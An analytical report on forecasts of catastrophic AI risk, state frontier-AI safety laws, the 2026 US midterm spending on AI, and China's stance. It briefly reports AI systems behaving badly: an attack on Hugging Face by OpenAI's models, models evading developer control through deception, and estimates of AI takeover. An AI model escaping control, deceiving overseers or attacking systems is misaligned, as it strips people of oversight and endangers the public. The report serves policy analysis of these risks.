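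Forecasts made much later were also too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median guess of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones.

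Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on national income or employment by now. This fits the sceptics' belief that society changes more slowly than technology.

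### From capability to catastrophe

Underestimating what AI can do is not the same as underestimating the danger. If only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, the risk is a product of two probabilities:

chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if powerful AI exists

The sceptics in the 2023 study already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. Raising this to 100% would increase their estimate of the risk only from 0.12% to 0.13%. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, or 1% if human-level AI existed by 2070. The higher figure is still a third of the AI experts' estimate, so most of the disagreement is about how likely advanced AI would be to cause extinction if it were built.

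Faster progress could also raise the second probability, because it leaves researchers less time to make AI safe and governments less time to react. It also makes a four-century gap between powerful AI and AI that runs the world harder to believe. People who were repeatedly surprised by AI should put less trust in low estimates that depend on slow change. This does not prove that the worried forecasters are right, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

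### Estimates in 2026

Some people who work on AI now give far higher figures for far shorter periods. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In a public lecture in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

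Constantin (2026) reports that an OpenAI board member puts the risk of AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Christiano puts the risk over three years near 50%, assuming that AI companies take no proactive steps. The table lists these with other estimates.

| Source and date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
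| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if companies take no proactive steps | Within three years | Near 50% |

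The figures are for different events and periods, so averaging them would be misleading. An AI takeover could leave most people alive, and an AI able to take over might not do so. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, much higher than his estimate for a takeover in that time. The first four rows are group medians, while the last three come from individuals who made the news because their estimates were alarming. These individual estimates are also more recent, so new evidence may explain some of the difference.

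Writers on uncommons risks often call them "low-probability, high-consequence" events. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 fits this description, since it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years does not fit, because it comes to about 1% a year, the same as the chance of a flood at the edge of an official US flood zone. Christiano's figure for the coming year is ten times as high. If either of them is right, AI is an uncommons risk only because it is unprecedented, not because it is improbable.

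People may neglect a 1 in 20,000 risk because they round it down to zero, but 10% is well above the thresholds in the insurance experiments. If someone believes Hubinger and still does nothing, there must be another reason, such as having no power over the outcome.

### Bias on both sides

Anyone who says that people doubt the warnings because they remember no AI catastrophe is assuming that the warnings are right. If the true risk is 0.1%, a person who estimates it at 0.1% has made no error for a bias to explain, however they arrived at the figure.

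The worried forecasters may also be biased. In Karger and colleagues' analysis, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. People who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This suggests that their forecasts reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of AI, though it could equally mean that the less worried participants underestimated all these risks.

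The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's online announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. In the 2023 study, both sides said that a change in their peers' views would be one of the best predictors of a change in their own. This could mean that they trust their peers' reasoning or that they follow the crowd.

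The claim that bias explains people's views of a risk is convincing only with evidence that doesn't depend on who is right about the risk. Research on floods had such evidence, because insurance sales fell while the danger stayed the same. For AI, we can compare people's actions with their own beliefs. The voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI would probably end humanity, but left it out of their top two issues, may be neglecting the risk by their own estimate. The sceptical forecasters show less sign of neglect, since at least some of them thought their low figures were high enough to demand action.

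Another check is whether people respond to evidence they named in advance. The sceptics said they would take demonstrations of dangerous behaviour seriously. Asking them again after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would help show whether they meant it. The concerned group should face the same check, since they said they would worry less if years passed without AI showing such abilities.

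### Price's argument from the size of the harm

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people can settle whether to take AI risk seriously without agreeing on its probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments test many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

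He was criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argued that the editors needed to be extremely sure the danger was not real before dismissing a threat to 8 billion people, and that they lacked the expertise to be that sure. Leading AI researchers disagreed with one another, but in his view the burden of proof was heavier for those who dismissed the danger, because everyone may die if they are wrong, while the world only wastes some effort if the worried researchers are wrong.

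Price compared the case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial flying, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for AI. The sceptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times that rate. The comparison is loose because nobody has said what in AI would correspond to one flight.

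The obvious objection, which Wiener recognised in his review, is that such reasoning can justify almost anything if the harm is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but for any tiny probability you give it, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

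Price gives two answers. The first is that people should rely on experts to separate serious warnings from invented ones. This is the weaker answer, because people who already fear a risk are more likely to become experts on it. The second is that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are not tiny. Even the sceptics' median of 0.12% is a chance of about 1 in 830, and people insure their homes against less likely events. But this answer need not persuade every sceptic. One sceptic's final forecast was 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2100, which is an expected loss of 8,000 lives over nearly eight decades. That person could accept Price's principle and still think other problems more urgent.

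Price's argument also supports some responses much better than others. An emergency department tests everyone with chest pain but doesn't operate on all of them. A low bar makes sense for studying AI risk, testing models and planning for an emergency, which do little harm if the fear proves groundless. Halting AI for decades needs a stronger case because it might delay treatments that would save many lives. It could also create new dangers, and anyone who gives weight to every imaginable disaster has to count those too.

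### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events in the past, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither is possible for AI extinction, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether someone who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting extinction.

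The tournament and its sequel provide considerable support for this view. Most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, whereas the extinction question runs to 2100. Even then, humanity's survival would be only weak evidence of which group was right. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the AI experts gave it 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1. In the 2023 study, final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, and one of the sceptics called such long-term forecasts "very unreliable".

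The wording of the question can also change the estimates. According to the discussion of the institute's announcement, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when answering in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. But nobody had tested this, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would make their estimates hard to interpret.

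Better forecasting methods may not help much. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones. An AI system's estimate of extinction by 2100 would be as hard to check as a person's.

Price replies that officials always have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is correct, though limited. Unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high. A government that rejects them all and takes no precautions has acted as if the risk were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for zero than for 20%.

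Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against a policy whose merit depends on the exact figure. Suppose a measure would halve the risk. It would save 4.8 million lives on average if the sceptics' 0.12% is right, and 800 million if the concerned group's 20% is right. If the measure itself did as much harm as 100,000 deaths, both groups should support it without having to settle who was right. If it meant giving up medical advances that would have saved 50 million people, the sceptics should oppose it and the concerned group should support it. Governments can therefore justify modest precautions with very poor estimates, but they would need to know much more about the risk than anyone does now to justify a long halt to AI.

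## AI safety laws and the 2026 elections: action before a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk between September 2025 and July 2026, before any AI catastrophe had happened. Short political terms and the lack of an affected constituency therefore do not fully explain why politicians neglect rare catastrophes.

### Four state bills

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener (not the law professor Jonathan Wiener) that the legislature passed in 2024. It covered frontier models (the most powerful AI systems) that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and required them to be able to shut each model down completely. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while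 Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Scott Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the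 control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and report on each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The state senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, and Newsom signed the final one on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

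In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, than the one that became law. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul accepted it only with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, ran the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

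Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But SB 315 was the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

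A competing bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, but it does not change their existing rights.

| | SB 1047, California (2024 veto) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
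|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Much the same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Power to forbid a dangerous release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
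| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Do the duties match the danger?

The three laws cover events as serious as a biological attack or the loss of control over an AI system. They mostly require developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. None of them sets a safety standard that models must meet. A company can comply by following a weak plan but can be fined for breaking an ambitious one, so developers have some reason to promise little.

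The fines are small for such large companies. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). At that rate, it takes in enough to pay the maximum fine for a first violation in 16 minutes. The maximum is also the same whether a violation endangers fifty people or everyone. By contrast, the European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be almost $1 billion for a company taking in money at Anthropic's rate.

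California's legislators also removed some of SB 53's stronger provisions before they passed it. An earlier version required audits from 2030. The final version dropped them, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers withhold their assessments of internal models from the public. It also required developers to report some categories of incident only if they cause actual harm. If a model escapes its developer's control and somebody is hurt, the developer must report it. If nobody is hurt and the damage is limited, the developer must report it only if the model used deception to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

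This last change suits an uncommons risk poorly, because near misses are among the few things people can learn from before a first disaster. A reporting rule like California's would not have covered the 1991 leak at Fukushima Daiichi, because it hurt nobody.

Checking compliance is difficult too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits address this criticism. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules. But the audit checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own plan, so a company can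 pass with a dangerous model if its plan allows it.

The duties are therefore the least demanding part of what the stated danger would justify, but they still have some value. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, several leading developers promised to publish safety plans, but they could have quietly abandoned that voluntary promise. Under these laws, a company that breaks its plan or misleads the public about it can face a penalty. Reports also help with the "evidence dilemma", a term the committee's analysis quotes from an international panel of experts. If legislators act early, their measures may prove unnecessary, and if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late. Requiring disclosure is a sensible first response, provided that legislators use the evidence. SB 53 states that more laws may be needed if smaller companies' models become dangerous (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California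 SB 53*, 2025).

### Why the laws passed, and why they shrank

Under James Q. Wilson's scheme, a policy that imposes costs on a few companies to protect everyone usually needs a scandal, a crisis or a determined campaigner to pass. These laws passed without an AI catastrophe, but they had campaigners. Scott Wiener returned with a new bill a year after the veto, and Bores made AI safety part of his run for Congress.

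Signing a law also brings politicians immediate credit, even if the protection comes later or never proves necessary. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he presented Illinois as a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A politician with a short term can gain from an inexpensive law that attracts attention, so these laws refute only the strict version of the short-terms explanation. They fit a weaker version, in which politicians adopt inexpensive, visible measures but put off expensive ones.

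According to the committee's analysis, however, legislators made the cuts to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The opponents were organised companies that knew what the bill would cost them, as the constituency explanation predicts. They could also afford to lobby. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000.

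In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz less than a day after it was reported, and the proposal collapsed, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Congress had still not passed a comparable safety law by the midterm elections of November 2026.

### Campaign money in 2026

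In those elections, both sides of the argument over AI spent money through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry side, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. On the other side, Public First wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrated on defeating candidates they considered too close to the industry.

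*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that industry groups had spent $27.9 million and their opponents $44.4 million, based on federal campaign filings up to 6 November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another count of $79 million in total.

| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in a New York primary | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
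| Leading the Future | Backed candidates in three competitive general-election races | All three lost |
| Public First | Spent about $15 million supporting Bores | Bores lost |
| Public First | Backed Democrats and Republicans in the general election | The Democrats won and most of the Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans | All ten lost |

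The national swing to the Democrats, who gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, makes these results hard to interpret. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. Public First's Republicans did worse than its Democrats, but they should have done about as well if voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI safety. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans as enthusiasts for AI, but this is weak evidence without the ratings of the Republicans who won.

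People who would die in a future catastrophe cannot donate, but the filings show that some of the people building AI gave money in support of caution. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped to fund the safety groups, and that anger among OpenAI's staff led Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. This is a fragile way to represent future victims, because it depends on a few wealthy donors and Anthropic has commercial interests of its own. Supporters of Leading the Future argue that regulation protects established companies from new competitors.

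*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the election makes a strong federal law much more likely. Hashim expects tough safety standards, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, early in 2027. With as many as 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would still need President Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even on Hashim's highest projections, Democrats would be 11 votes short of that in the Senate and 29 in the House.

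### What voters wanted

Few people voted mainly because of AI. Hashim and colleagues report a New York Times and Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, compared with 22% for the economy. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, 1% said AI had driven their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

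CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. This is compatible with the earlier result if AI was a common secondary concern, since voters can call any number of issues major but only one the most important.

Voters were much clearer when they voted on AI infrastructure directly. In 41 local ballot contests over data centres, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference in these votes between Democratic and Republican areas.

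People living near a proposed data centre are an affected constituency in the full sense. They know who they are and what the data centre might do to their electricity bills and water supply, and they organised quickly. Other groups have formed around different harms. Young union members in Michigan told a Democratic adviser that they feared for the careers they were just beginning. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have sued developers. Like the founder of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, these parents took action after losing a child. By October 2026, eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI over harm to minors.

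Catastrophic risk did come up in the campaign. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and beat his Republican opponent. But Hashim and colleagues think AI mostly influenced voters by adding to wider concerns about corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

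### Can everyday harms create demand for safety rules?

Some campaigners want to use these concerns to win rules against catastrophes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. It recommends campaigning first on jobs and children, then directing the pressure towards general safety rules.

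A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. On average, messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were the most receptive to messages about existential risk, that theme came fourth of the six.

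This is good evidence that the jobs messages appealed to more people than the extinction messages. It does not show how many people would act on either, because respondents had to choose a best and a worst message even if none would get them to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one could lower the theme's score, as one about a chatbot acting as a therapist did for mental health. The survey also took place before the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and Hubinger's warning.

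More importantly, the survey tested only the first half of the strategy. Respondents were not asked whether people who act out of concern for jobs or children go on to support rules against engineered pandemics or the loss of control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that they could, because some remedies address both kinds of danger. A law that responds to suicides linked to chatbots by requiring tests before release, independent audits and liability would create inspectors and procedures that officials could later use for larger dangers. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one broad agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and accept that a campaign might achieve nothing more than age limits for chatbots.

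The strategy's success probably depends on the remedy. Audits and testing can apply to many dangers, while a retraining programme or a discount on electricity does nothing about a biological weapon. Local limits on data centres fall in between. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, so voters worried about their bills may slow AI development without meaning to. But developers can build elsewhere, and slower construction does not make existing models safer.

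The history of the state laws gives the strategy only limited support. Labour groups joined the coalition for SB 53 even though it does little to protect jobs. This suggests that groups with everyday concerns will support legislation on catastrophic risk. But all three laws passed before the November 2026 ballot measures, and legislators acted on catastrophic risk without waiting for mass pressure over jobs or electricity bills.

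A better test would show randomly chosen people a message about jobs, children or extinction, or no message. Researchers would then ask participants what sacrifices they would accept, such as a six-month delay in a new model, for a rule that reduces only catastrophic risk. If the jobs message raised support for that rule, concern about jobs would have increased concern about catastrophe.

### The fear of displacement

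Opponents of the strategy fear that popular concerns will use up the time and attention needed to address catastrophic risk. At a post-election event that Mills describes, Nick Penniman, the founder of a political reform group, said he understood the idea of "starting with kids" but thought AI was moving too fast to deal with one issue at a time. He wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before their release.

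The election may strengthen this worry. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that voters will judge Democrats in 2028 by whether their AI policies have changed how people feel in daily life. Lower electricity bills or safer chatbots could do this within two years, but voters would see no effect from a rule that prevented an engineered pandemic. If the new Congress passes measures with visible benefits and drops those that prevent catastrophes, short terms would be a plausible reason.

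People can also dislike AI without worrying about its largest risks. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that much of the American left hates and mocks AI but refuses to engage seriously with what it might do to humanity. People who think AI barely works have reason to oppose data centres, but not to demand protection from superintelligence.

Other critics think the reverse, that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, objects to a "disproportionate focus" on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at almost all mental work. It argues that this hypothetical milestone takes priority over every other goal, and asks whose interests that serves. Its *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to put issues rooted in people's lives first. Hoes and Gilardi's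 experiments with headlines are evidence against this kind of displacement, but they did not test whether concern about present harms displaces concern about catastrophe.

### China's leaders face no competitive elections

If short terms cause neglect, leaders who do not have to win elections should neglect catastrophic AI risk less. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and has no term limit as president, so he could expect to still be in office when a long-term precaution brings benefits.

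The evidence from 2026 is mixed. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that on 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

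But neither the plan nor the essay is a law. China's cabinet listed a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Elected politicians in California passed binding rules on catastrophic risk that were in force ten months before the planning agency's announcement. The European Union, whose politicians also face elections, has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. On this comparison, freedom from elections has not made China act sooner.

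China has regulated other AI risks firmly. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. The government can impose checks before release when it sees a threat to its own authority. This suggests that whether leaders regulate a risk depends more on what they consider threatening than on how long they expect to stay in office.

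The comparison is a weak test, though, because the two countries differ in much more than their elections. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so Chinese leaders may think they have longer to act. Many of the officials who would enforce a law do have short time horizons, because local leaders in China usually change posts every few years and economic growth has long helped them win promotion.

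### Rivalry as another reason to hold back

Both governments also fear falling behind. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, Trump wrote that only China was happy about opposition to AI and data centres, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*).

A leader with this fear might decide against slowing down even after judging the danger correctly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe if both countries race, and each country that slows down lowers that chance by four percentage points. Suppose also that falling behind is as bad for a country as five more points of risk, and getting ahead is as good as five fewer. The table shows the total harm to one country, measured in points of risk.

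| | The other country races | The other country slows down |
|---|---|---|
| This country races | 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| This country slows down | 6 + 5 = 11 | 2 |

Each country loses one point less by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and lose 10 points each, although they would lose only 2 each if both slowed down. The numbers are invented, but herders face the same problem on a common pasture. Neither longer terms of office nor a better understanding of the probability of a catastrophe would solve it.

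Rivalry with China helps explain why three states passed safety laws and the federal government did not, because competition with China is mainly a concern in Washington. Short terms cannot explain this difference, since American governors and state legislators serve terms of two or four years, much like members of Congress and the president. Rivalry also fits the content of the state laws, since writing a safety plan barely slows a company down, whereas a ban on releasing dangerous models might. Other differences could explain the gap too. Any of the fifty states can pass a law, while a minority of senators can block most bills in Congress.

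Politicians can also use rivalry as an excuse for inaction. A government that holds back only because of its rival should welcome limits that bind both countries, and accept precautions that don't put it at a disadvantage in the race, such as reporting near misses. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. For such limits to work, each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, such as monitoring large data centres. If a government refused inspections even when its rival accepted them, the refusal would be hard to justify by rivalry alone.
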